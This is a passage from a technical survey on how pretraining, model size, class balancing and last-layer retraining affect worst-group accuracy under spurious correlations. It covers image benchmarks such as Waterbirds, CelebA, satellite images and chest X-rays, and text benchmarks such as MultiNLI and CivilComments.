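Their explanation is based on memorization. A model large enough to fit all 4,795 Waterbirds training images can either classify by background and memorize the 240 exceptions, or classify by bird and memorize every image whose bird its features do not identify. If those features are right 90% of the time, the second option means memorizing about 480 images. Training favours solutions with small weights, and memorizing each image makes the weights larger, so the model classifies by background. A small model cannot memorize 240 images, and because the loss counts the rare groups equally,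 it has to learn to classify by bird.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, and the model has enough extra dimensions to memorize training examples, then with high probability the classifier with the widest margin misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. The proof assumes that at least 99.95% of the training examples follow the spurious correlation, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, so it shows that the mechanism can occur but doesn't predict the size of its effect on that benchmark.

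Their simulations are closer to the benchmark. Larger models did worse only when most examples followed the correlation and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. If either condition failed, larger models did better. This suggests how pretraining could reverse the effect. If pretraining gave a model bird features that were right 98% of the time, the model would have to memorize only about 96 images when classifying by bird, compared with 240 when classifying by background.

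In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets, other convolutional networks and BERT in several sizes with ERM. Among the pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and neither better nor worse on CelebA. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. When they trained the same architectures from random weights, size made almost no difference on any dataset.

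The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different losses. Sagawa and colleagues also ran ERM, but WGA was poor at every model size, so it had little room to fall as models grew. Pham and colleagues used ERM and found that WGA can improve as pretrained networks grow.

The table of four network families above shows that the effect of network size depends on the pretraining data. In every family, the largest network has the best WGA with ImageNet-21k weights but scores below the medium one with ImageNet-1k weights. Some of those drops are tiny (0.2 points for DeiT-III) and could be noise, but BiT's largest network loses 4.6 points. Extra capacity seems to help only when there is enough pretraining data.

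### Class balancing and model size

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, argued that both sides had overlooked the balance between classes. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one. Three common remedies need only class labels:

- **Subsetting** discards images from the larger class until the classes are equal.
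- **Upsampling** keeps every image but draws the smaller class more often.
- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the class ratio.

The best remedy depends on which class contains the rare groups. On CelebA, the only very small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them while cutting the non-blond men from 66,874 to about 11,700, so the ratio of non-blond to blond men falls from about 48:1 to about 8:1. On Waterbirds, subsetting discards about 70% of the landbirds, including about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls.

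Upsampling and upweighting change the odds in the same way in theory, but in long training runs on CelebA, WGA rose early with both methods and then collapsed to about its level without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits the rare images because it sees each of them so often. Izmailov and colleagues had recorded the same collapse in a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where drawing the two classes equally often gave a WGA of 76.8% with early stopping and 46.1% at the end of training.

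LaBonte and colleagues therefore propose a mixture that discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to match. With ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a successor to ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the mixture was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds, at 81.1%, and subsetting was the best on CelebA, at 74.1%. Selecting the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices. The CelebA score is 23 points above the best of the 78 ERM models, which shows that much of the backbones' failure on CelebA came from the class ratio. It is still about 15 points below DFR with a ResNet-50.

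They then varied the size of the network, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters for ConvNeXt-V2 and from 4.4 million to 109 million for BERT. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had better WGA, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, WGA stayed flat or fell as the models grew. Average accuracy rose with size in every case.

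Repeating Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing made the trend on Waterbirds much more favourable to large models. On CelebA, balancing raised the scores of all the ResNets, but larger ones still did no better than smaller ones. This CelebA result is one exception to the claim that scaling helps only with suitable class balancing. Another is that larger ResNets did better on Waterbirds even without balancing in Pham and colleagues' original runs.

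Sagawa and colleagues found the 2020 result with a loss that weights all four groups equally, which also balances the classes, although LaBonte and colleagues describe it as a result about ERM on unbalanced classes. Balanced classes alone therefore cannot explain why larger models did better in 2024. The 2024 experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks end to end, while the 2020 ones used a small ResNet and random projections, and that difference is probably at least as important as class balance.

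### Spectral imbalance

Balancing the classes leaves a gap between the groups inside each class. To look for its source, LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely the features of each group spread out. For group *g*, with feature vectors *z*ᵢ and average vector *z̄*_g, they computed the covariance matrix

Σ_g = (1/*n*_g) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*_g)(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*_g)ᵀ.

Its eigenvalues are the variances of the features along their principal directions, and the largest, λ₁, is the variance along the direction in which the group spreads most. For each class *y* they then compared the rarer group with the more common one:

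ρ(*y*) = λ₁(rarer group in class *y*) / λ₁(more common group in class *y*).

ρ is 1 when the features of both groups are equally spread out. On all four datasets, two of images and two of text, ρ was at least 1 in every class, except for one class in one CelebA run. For example, the features of waterbirds on land were more spread out than those of waterbirds on water, even though the network had trained with balanced classes. LaBonte and colleagues call this difference in spread spectral imbalance.

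A wide spread in a group's features could cause errors. Suppose two groups' centres are equally far from the boundary between the classes, and each group's features are normally distributed in that direction. If the boundary is two standard deviations from the common group's centre, about 2% of that group's images fall on the wrong side. If the rare group's standard deviation is twice as large, the boundary is only one standard deviation from its centre, and about 16% of its images fall on the wrong side.

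The evidence that this happens in practice is modest. In nine of twelve runs, the class with the largest ρ also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. Random guessing would pick the matching class about half the time on two-class datasets and a third of the time on MultiNLI, which has three classes. All six runs on CelebA and CivilComments (online comments labelled toxic or not) matched, but only one of the three on MultiNLI did. The group with the largest spread also did not always perform worst.

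The measurement does not show that the wide spread causes errors. A network that has seen few waterbirds on land may represent them inconsistently, so the spread could instead result from poor learning. LaBonte and colleagues also measured the spread at only one small model size per dataset, so their measurement cannot explain why larger models do better.

### Factors that change together

ConvNeXt Large differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size, pretraining images and pretraining recipe. The 20-point gain from the backbone under ERM combines the effects of all these differences. Surveys mostly use public pretrained weights, which do not cover every combination of architecture, size and data.

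The pretraining recipe alone can make a large difference. DeiT-III Base and ViT-B/16 are nearly the same transformer, with almost equal parameter counts, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They differ mainly in recipe, yet Ghosal and Li report a WGA of 82.5% for DeiT-III Base and 89.3% for ViT-B/16. This 6.8-point gap is larger than the transformer's lead over the ResNet-50 in Liu, Xu and colleagues' grid. Differences in fine-tuning may also contribute to the gap.

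The effect of pretraining data is the best isolated of the four, because Ghosal and Li compare weights from both ImageNet collections within each family. Switching the largest network in each family from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised Waterbirds scores by between 10.6 points (ConvNeXt) and 25.8 points (Swin). But ImageNet-21k has more images, more classes and more bird species, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. On the grey-hair version of CelebA, where bird species are irrelevant, the same switch added 6.5 points for DeiT-III Base and 1.5 points for the largest BiT network. These smaller gains are consistent with the extra bird species explaining much of the gain on Waterbirds, although the grey-hair scores were already above 87% and had less room to rise.

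### Backbones from 2025 and 2026

Stronger and newer backbones do not always score well. Zaazou and Thomas also tested a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt backbone. Its WGA on Waterbirds was 47.2% with no training on the benchmark and 57.1% after they fitted an ordinary last layer to its frozen features. When every training bird appeared on its usual background, fitting the last layer lowered WGA to 31.3%. A frozen ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights scores above 57.1% in the same kind of test, so in this case newer and broader pretraining helped less than pretraining on labelled objects. These scores are all for frozen features, and fine-tuning might change the order.

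A strong backbone can also inherit the bias of a weak one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies pretrained networks that learn from labels produced by a weaker pretrained network. In its theory, the stronger network always outperforms its teacher, given enough data, if the rare group makes up the same proportion of both networks' training data. If the proportions differ, it may not do so even with unlimited data. Experiments with ten pairs of networks on Waterbirds and other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

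Papers that propose new methods still often use the older ResNet-50 backbone. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses it with ImageNet weights throughout, and lists 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for DFR on Waterbirds. Both baselines are about five points below the 97.2% that ConvNeXt Large reached with ERM and DFR in 2022, so beating them shows an improvement for ResNet-50 but not a new best result on the benchmark.

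## Satellite images, chest X-rays and text

Waterbirds and CelebA consist of ordinary photographs, like ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues also ran experiments on satellite images and chest X-rays, reasoning that a network cannot do well on images so unlike ImageNet's just by reusing features from pretraining. They used two text benchmarks to test whether the findings hold outside images.

### Satellite images

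WILDS-FMoW is part of WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data that occur in practice. The task is to classify a satellite image as one of 62 types of building or land use. The groups are regions of the world, regardless of label, so WGA here means the lowest accuracy in any region. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, while Africa and Oceania supply about 2% each. The test images are also newer, dating from 2016 and 2017, while the training images date from before 2016.

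The region therefore poses a different problem from the background in Waterbirds. The aim is a classifier that also works in regions with few training images, not one that ignores the region.

A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on FMoW, although the training set has about 77,000 images, 16 times as many as Waterbirds. Supervised ImageNet pretraining did best and self-supervised pretraining came close. Since ImageNet's labels have little to do with land use, the benefit of pretraining probably comes from general visual features.

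Those features were not enough by themselves. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to their networks before and after training on FMoW, and training improved every network's score. On Waterbirds, most networks gained little or nothing from training. Training on FMoW still helps with newer pretraining. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that a CLIP vision transformer did poorly on FMoW without any training on it and improved substantially with fine-tuning.

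The training method made little difference. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, ERM reached a WGA of 31.4% and group DRO with early stopping reached 33.1%. DFR raised these to 41.6% and 42.5%. Part of that roughly ten-point gain probably comes from adapting the last layer to newer images, not from treating rare regions better.

A better backbone improved the score by about the same amount again. ConvNeXt Small, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 50.6% after DFR. At the time, the best score on the public WILDS leaderboard was 47.6% and the next best was 35.5%. The comparison favours DFR because it trained on the validation set, which the leaderboard's standard rules don't allow.

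Baselines on this dataset vary widely. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) lists plain ERM at 47.6% in the worst region and 67.1% on average. The worst-region figure is 16 points above the ERM baseline of Izmailov and colleagues, a bigger difference than they got from either DFR or the stronger backbone.

### Chest X-rays

CXR-14 is a dataset of chest X-rays, and the benchmark task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network can therefore score well by detecting the drain but miss untreated patients, whom clinicians most need it to find.

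Only about 5% of the images are positive, so Izmailov and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing gives 50%. They compute it once for sick patients with a drain and once for those without, and report the lower figure.

On the other three image datasets, networks' WGA after DFR rose almost linearly with their ordinary accuracy. This relationship did not hold on the X-rays. DFR often did not improve a network, and for the standard DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) it raised worst-group AUC only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

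The explanation Izmailov and colleagues give is about which patients are in the data. To their knowledge, CXR-14 has no healthy patients with a chest drain. This has two consequences:

- Relying on the drain doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, unlike relying on the background in Waterbirds. In these data a drain always means a sick patient, so there is no reason to make the last layer ignore it.
- DFR cannot build its usual balanced set, because one of the four groups is empty. They fitted the last layer to all the validation images without balancing, which worked best.

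Worst-group AUC normally compares healthy patients with sick patients who have no drain. No image in that comparison shows a drain, so a feature that responds only to drains adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Removing that feature from the last layer therefore cannot improve the AUC. The classifier needs better features for the lung itself, and drains in the training images may have made it less likely to learn them. This last claim is an inference, but it is consistent with the small gains from DFR.

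Supervised ImageNet weights gave the best features on the chest X-rays of CXR-14 too, and fine-tuning on the X-rays improved the features of every network in the survey. CXR-14 was the only image dataset where the network needed data augmentation to do well. But augmentation can hurt on unfamiliar images. On FMoW, MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, lowered WGA after DFR from 42% to 30%.

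### Negation words and toxic comments

In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. The rarest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 pairs, under 1% of the training set. The groups are imbalanced even though the three classes are equally common.

Izmailov and colleagues trained several language models on it with ERM. The table shows the effects of the starting weights and the model. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

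| Model | Pretraining | Average accuracy | WGA with ERM | WGA after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | none | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| BERT-Base | Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5% | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| BERT-Base | English Wikipedia and books | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | English Wikipedia and books | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | its standard weights | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
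| DeBERTa-Large | its standard weights | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Whether a model is pretrained matters far more than which text it is pretrained on. The multilingual model, which was pretrained on much less English, lost four points of WGA under ERM and less than two after DFR, while the model with no pretraining lost 40 and 28.

As on Waterbirds, the gains from a better backbone and a better last layer overlap. Moving from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large gained 15 points with ERM and 11 after DFR, while DFR added 7.7 points to BERT-Base but only 1.9 to DeBERTa-Base. DeBERTa-Large with ERM also beat BERT-Base with group DRO, which reached 73.5%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the DeBERTa models also took longer inputs.

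CivilComments behaves more like CelebA. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of gender, sexuality, race or religion. In the training set, 16% of comments that mention one of these are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. The correlation is weak, but non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

On this dataset, retraining the last layer or balancing the classes achieves most of the gains. BERT-Base reached 61.0% with ERM and 78.8% after DFR, which retrains the last layer. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, with early stopping and no group labels in training, gave 78.9%. Group DRO reached 80.4%.

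LaBonte and colleagues found that WGA fell most steeply with model size on CivilComments, when they balanced the classes in the wrong way or not at all. On MultiNLI, larger BERT models did much better throughout. They think this is partly because no BERT model they tested was large enough to fit all the training pairs.

CivilComments scores are not always comparable because two versions of the benchmark are in use. One merges all the identity categories into a single cue, giving four groups, while the other keeps eight identities separate, giving 16 overlapping groups. The figures above are for the four-group version.

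### How pretrained models use the exceptions

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested one explanation for why pretraining helps a language model resist a misleading cue. It used two tasks, each with a separate test set of hard cases.

In two of the text tasks, the spurious cue is word overlap rather than negation. In MultiNLI, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. The HANS test set includes thousands of exceptions, such as "the judge near the doctor slept", which does not imply "the doctor slept". The other task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Questions with identical words usually do, but the PAWS test set contains pairs where swapping words changes the meaning.

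Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs and averaged five runs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text (160 GB instead of 16 GB).

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
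| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, accuracy on HANS is at chance. Pretraining, a larger model and more pretraining text each raise it, by 27 points in all. On PAWS, pretraining barely changes accuracy, and BERT-Base scores lower than the same network trained from random weights.

MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which the words overlap completely but the first sentence does not imply the second. Tu and colleagues propose that a pretrained model learns much more from these few exceptions than a model starting from random weights can. This is a narrower claim than saying that pretraining alone teaches a model that word order matters.

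To test it, they sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and after a cut of 6.4% most pretrained models were close to chance, as bad as models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. RoBERTa-Large did slightly better than the others. The largest cut removed many thousands of pairs, far more than the 727 exact exceptions, so it also removed many near misses.

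A second removal experiment is cleaner because it deleted so few examples. Tu and colleagues raised BERT-Base's PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9% by training it on related datasets as well as the Quora pairs. They then deleted the 228 exceptions among the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs, which had the same words but different meanings, and accuracy dropped to 38.2%. Deleting 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%. Deleting the 727 exceptions from MultiNLI, one of the extra datasets, made no more difference than random deletion. The extra data had helped the model learn from the exceptions in the Quora data.

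A model needs more exceptions when they are harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on hard examples, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates. On PAWS, the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and differ in subtler ways. The few hundred exceptions in the Quora data were probably too few.

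Exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier work that stopped training sooner had reported 53.8% on HANS for the same model, almost nine points below the result with longer training. Choosing a stopping point by average accuracy will therefore underestimate how well pretrained models can do on the rare cases.

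Tu and colleagues did not retrain the last layer for any of these scores. A model trained on data without exceptions might therefore still have had useful features that its last layer did not use, as in the grey-background test on Waterbirds.

There is some evidence against that for word overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface cues, edited the text to check which cues a classifier relied on, and built balanced groups from those cues for DFR. Retraining only the last layer did no better than ERM on MultiNLI and HANS, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points on BERT. They argue that a linear layer cannot reweight sentence patterns spread across three classes. Another possible cause is that they took the balanced groups from the training data, which can also make DFR work badly on images.

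### Newer language models

Recent studies of worst-group accuracy on text still use old models. Hill et al. and Park et al. used BERT in 2025. Ravuru and Srivastava used BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, partly because earlier work had shown which cues each model relies on.

In this comparison, a stronger text encoder did not help against every cue. With ERM, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT about 52%, but on the 16-group version of CivilComments BERT scored 59.0% and RoBERTa 55.7%. DFR raised both CivilComments scores to about 72%. RoBERTa's additional pretraining text helped it learn sentence structure, which HANS tests, but did not help it separate mentions of identity from toxicity.

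Much larger models can still pick up the word-overlap cue. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, then continued training on pairs written by another copy of the model. When they selected these pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the HANS pairs that break this rule fell towards zero.

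Synthetic pairs chosen at random had no such consistent effect. Zhang and Pavlick counted about 8% of the synthetic pairs with complete overlap as exceptions to the rule, not far below the 10% in MultiNLI. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' conclusion that a pretrained model can learn from a small share of exceptions but has none to learn from when the correlation is total.

Prompting a general-purpose model avoids training it on the benchmark, where it could learn spurious cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares three prompted models with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and reports average accuracies of 81.5% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against 87.8% for RoBERTa. With every noun deleted, RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy and the three prompted models kept between 36% and 56%. Many pairs make little sense without nouns, so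 more of RoBERTa's score may come from surface patterns in the dataset. These are not worst-group accuracies, so they don't show how often the newer models misjudge an entailment that contains "never".

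## When pretraining should help and when it should not

Pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy (WGA) of ordinary training by more than 50 points on Waterbirds, but on CelebA no backbone raised it much above 50%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data but does not correct bias within that data. This distinction might explain such differences.

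CelebA fits the rule. Waterbirds seems to break it, because its spurious correlation is a bias in the training data, yet pretraining helps greatly. Most of the conflict comes from how Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure robustness and from what they hold fixed in their theory.

### Shifts inside and outside the training data's range

A distribution shift is a change between the data a model trains on and the data it is later applied to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift *in-support* if every new input could reasonably have come from the training distribution. Suppose that 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the proportions reverse at test time. This shift is in-support because the training set includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a model that relies on the setting will fail.

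A shift is *out-of-support* if some new inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. For example, a model might train on daytime photographs and then have to classify photographs taken at night. It can fail even if its training data had no misleading cue.

Waterbirds and CelebA are in-support by this definition, because every test group also appears in the training set. Waterbirds is a borderline case, though, since waterbirds on land make up only 1% of its training images.

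### The theorem on starting weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues base the rule on a theorem about logistic regression. Each input is a vector of features *x* with a label *y* of 1 or −1, and training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

*L*(*w*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)).

The theorem needs two assumptions. All training inputs must lie in a subspace *W* with fewer dimensions than the feature vector, so there is at least one direction that the training data never use. The loss must also have a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, starting from weights *w*_init, then converges to

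*ŵ* = *w*\* + (the part of *w*_init orthogonal to *W*).

The term *w*\* lies in *W* and depends only on the training data. Pretraining affects the result through *w*_init, and so only in directions absent from the training data.

The proof rests on the form of each gradient step:

*w* ← *w* + η Σ *y* *x* / (1 + exp(*y* *w*·*x*)), where η is the learning rate.

Each gradient descent step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights. This sum lies in *W*, so the part of the weights orthogonal to *W* never changes. That part doesn't affect the training loss, because its product with every training input is zero. The rest of the weights therefore develop as if it were absent. Within *W* the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

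### A worked example with three features

Suppose a bird classifier has three features. The bird feature is 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird. The background feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. The night feature is 1 for a waterbird's outline in the dark, −1 for a landbird's, and 0 in every daytime photograph.

The training set has 200 waterbirds and 200 landbirds, all photographed by day. In each class the bird feature matches the label 90% of the time and the background feature 95% of the time, independently of each other:

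| Bird feature | Background feature | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| matches the label | matches the label | 342 |
| matches the label | misleads | 18 |
| misleads | matches the label | 38 |
| misleads | misleads | 2 |

No weights can classify all 400 images correctly, and the loss has a minimum. For independent yes-or-no features like these, the best weight on each feature is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label. That is ln(90/10) = 2.20 for the bird feature and ln(95/5) = 2.94 for the background feature. The night feature is zero in every training image, so gradient steps leave its weight at its starting value.

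| Start | Starting weights (bird, background, night) | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | (0, 0, 0) | (2.20, 2.94, 0) |
| Pretraining | (5, 0, 3) | (2.20, 2.94, 3) |

The pretrained classifier started with ideal weights for daytime photographs, since it relied on the bird and ignored the background. Training on the biased data erased that advantage. A waterbird on land in daylight has features (1, −1, 0), and both classifiers give it a score of about −0.75, so they label it a landbird. They misclassify every waterbird on land, although the bird feature is correct for 90% of them.

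The two classifiers differ at night. If only the outline is visible, a waterbird has features (0, 0, 1). The classifier without pretraining gives it a score of zero, or a 50% probability of being a waterbird, while the pretrained one gives it a score of 3, or a 95% probability. But the theorem does not guarantee that the inherited weight is a good one. If pretraining had left a weight of −3 on the night feature, training would have preserved that too.

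### Effective robustness

To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. On many shifts, models trained from scratch fall close to a straight line when researchers plot accuracy on the shifted data against ordinary accuracy. The line is straighter after the probit transformation Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit

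Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *a* Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*

to a set of models trained from scratch. A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that this line predicts for it.

A pretrained model can therefore be much more accurate on the shifted data and still have no effective robustness, if its ordinary accuracy also rises by enough to predict the whole gain.

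Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew the line for ImageNet using 78 models trained from scratch, then plotted 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models against it. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness. Insufficient scale is unlikely to explain this, since the largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

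### Tests on altered and natural images

ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-V2 differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built four shifts by altering ImageNet. A tinted image in these tests blends 75% original picture with 25% solid colour.

| Shift | Type | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | in-support | half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | random colours | near zero |
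| Label shift | in-support | 500 common classes, 500 rare ones | common and rare classes swapped | near zero |
| Unseen tint | out-of-support | no tint | random colours | substantial |
| Flip | out-of-support | upright | upside down | substantial |

The pretrained models were CLIP and AugReg, both vision transformers of the same size as the model trained from scratch. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning the rest, a common way to protect pretrained features, did not help on the in-support shifts. Neither did starting CLIP's fine-tuning from its zero-shot classifier, which is built from captions. A weakness of the design is that the baseline line came from a single model at epochs 50 to 85 rather than from many different models.

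Fine-tuning settings did change the result for the spurious tint. CLIP kept considerable effective robustness when fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for few epochs, but its accuracy on both kinds of data was lower. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) had found a similar pattern in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, where pretrained models had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by convergence. A model whose weights are still close to their pretrained values has not yet learned the bias in the new data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that combining a fully fine-tuned model with one that never saw the biased data can help for the same reason.

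Natural shifts mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used its output to estimate the ratio of each shifted image's probability under ImageNet's distribution to its probability under the shifted distribution. They classed images with a ratio below 0.2 as out-of-support. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pretraining increased effective robustness far more on the out-of-support part than on the in-support part. The gap shrank but remained large after they reweighted the images so that both parts were equally difficult for models trained from scratch.

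Only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R were in-support. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining gave little effective robustness even on the 8,080 images the classifier labeled out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that those images are harder rather than unfamiliar. That is plausible, but it also means that the classifier's labels are not enough to predict where pretraining will help.

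### Satellite images: pretraining and DFR fix different errors

If pretraining and methods such as DFR address different failures, combining them should help more than either one alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a satellite image benchmark where the test images are newer than the training images and some regions are rare. They compared a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 with 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on random subsets of the data, and applied DFR with and without pretraining. Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them gave the most.

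They then identified the test images that each change corrected, meaning those the baseline usually got wrong and the altered model usually got right over 64 runs. The images that pretraining corrected overlapped little with those that DFR corrected, and the combined model corrected most of both sets. The overlap would have been large if the two methods had made the same improvement in different ways.

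The overlap result does not show which failure pretraining and DFR each fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from pretraining to extrapolation across years and the gain from DFR to better balance across regions. But some of DFR's gain may again come from adapting the last layer to newer images.

A smaller experiment tests both failures under controlled conditions. It uses a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which 80% of the training images had a tint specific to their class. The test images had random tints and a black border that never appeared in training. Pretraining and random tinting of the training images each gave effective robustness on their own. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The sets of images that the two methods corrected overlapped more than on FMoW, probably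 because every test image had both a border and an unreliable tint.

### CelebA: 64 edited portraits

The rule also implies that if pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data must be free of bias but need not be large or varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA's blond-hair task.

Fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on the whole CelebA training set gave very little effective robustness compared with training from scratch. The researchers then built a training set of 64 images from 32 portraits and an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour. An image-editing model changed the hair colour from a written instruction. Because it also tended to alter features such as skin tone and eye colour, the researchers kept only its changes to the hair, so hair colour was the only consistent difference between the two classes. All 64 images showed women.

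Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more images. The pretrained model was more accurate on men than we would expect from a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women. If gender is coded as zero for women, it resembles the night feature in the worked example. The training data contain no information about how to classify men, so the starting weights matter.

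Training on unedited portraits of 64 women, half of them blond, also produced a robust and accurate model, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues found editing more effective. Much of the benefit therefore came from balancing the classes and keeping gender constant.

The recipe needs more images than the small training set suggests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 small training sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited portraits. Someone with only 64 images could not tune it this way.

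### Why Waterbirds looks like an exception

Pretraining improved ERM by 53 points on Waterbirds in Joshi and colleagues' runs, but the rule seems to predict a small gain because Waterbirds is an in-support shift.

Part of the explanation is that the rule concerns effective robustness, while the 53-point gain is absolute. Average accuracy also rose, from 88.5% to 97.3%, and a steep enough baseline could account for the whole gain.

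*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides evidence that the Waterbirds line is steep. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the benchmark from scratch. A discriminative classifier, the ordinary kind, learns the probability of the label given the image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is for each label and picks the label that makes the image most probable. Their discriminative ERM network had an ordinary accuracy of 88.8% and a WGA of 32.2%, while their generative classifier, a diffusion model, had 96.8% and 79.4%. Both kinds of model lay on the same trend line, so Li and colleagues count the 47-point difference in WGA as no effective robustness.

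A rough calculation extends this to pretraining. A probit line through those two results predicts a WGA of about 83% at 97.3% ordinary accuracy. The pretrained ERM network of Joshi and colleagues had that accuracy but a WGA of only 65.7%. The baseline is weak because it rests on two points from another team's experiments, and the two teams may have averaged accuracy differently. Still, the calculation shows how a gain of 53 points can coincide with an effective robustness of zero or less.

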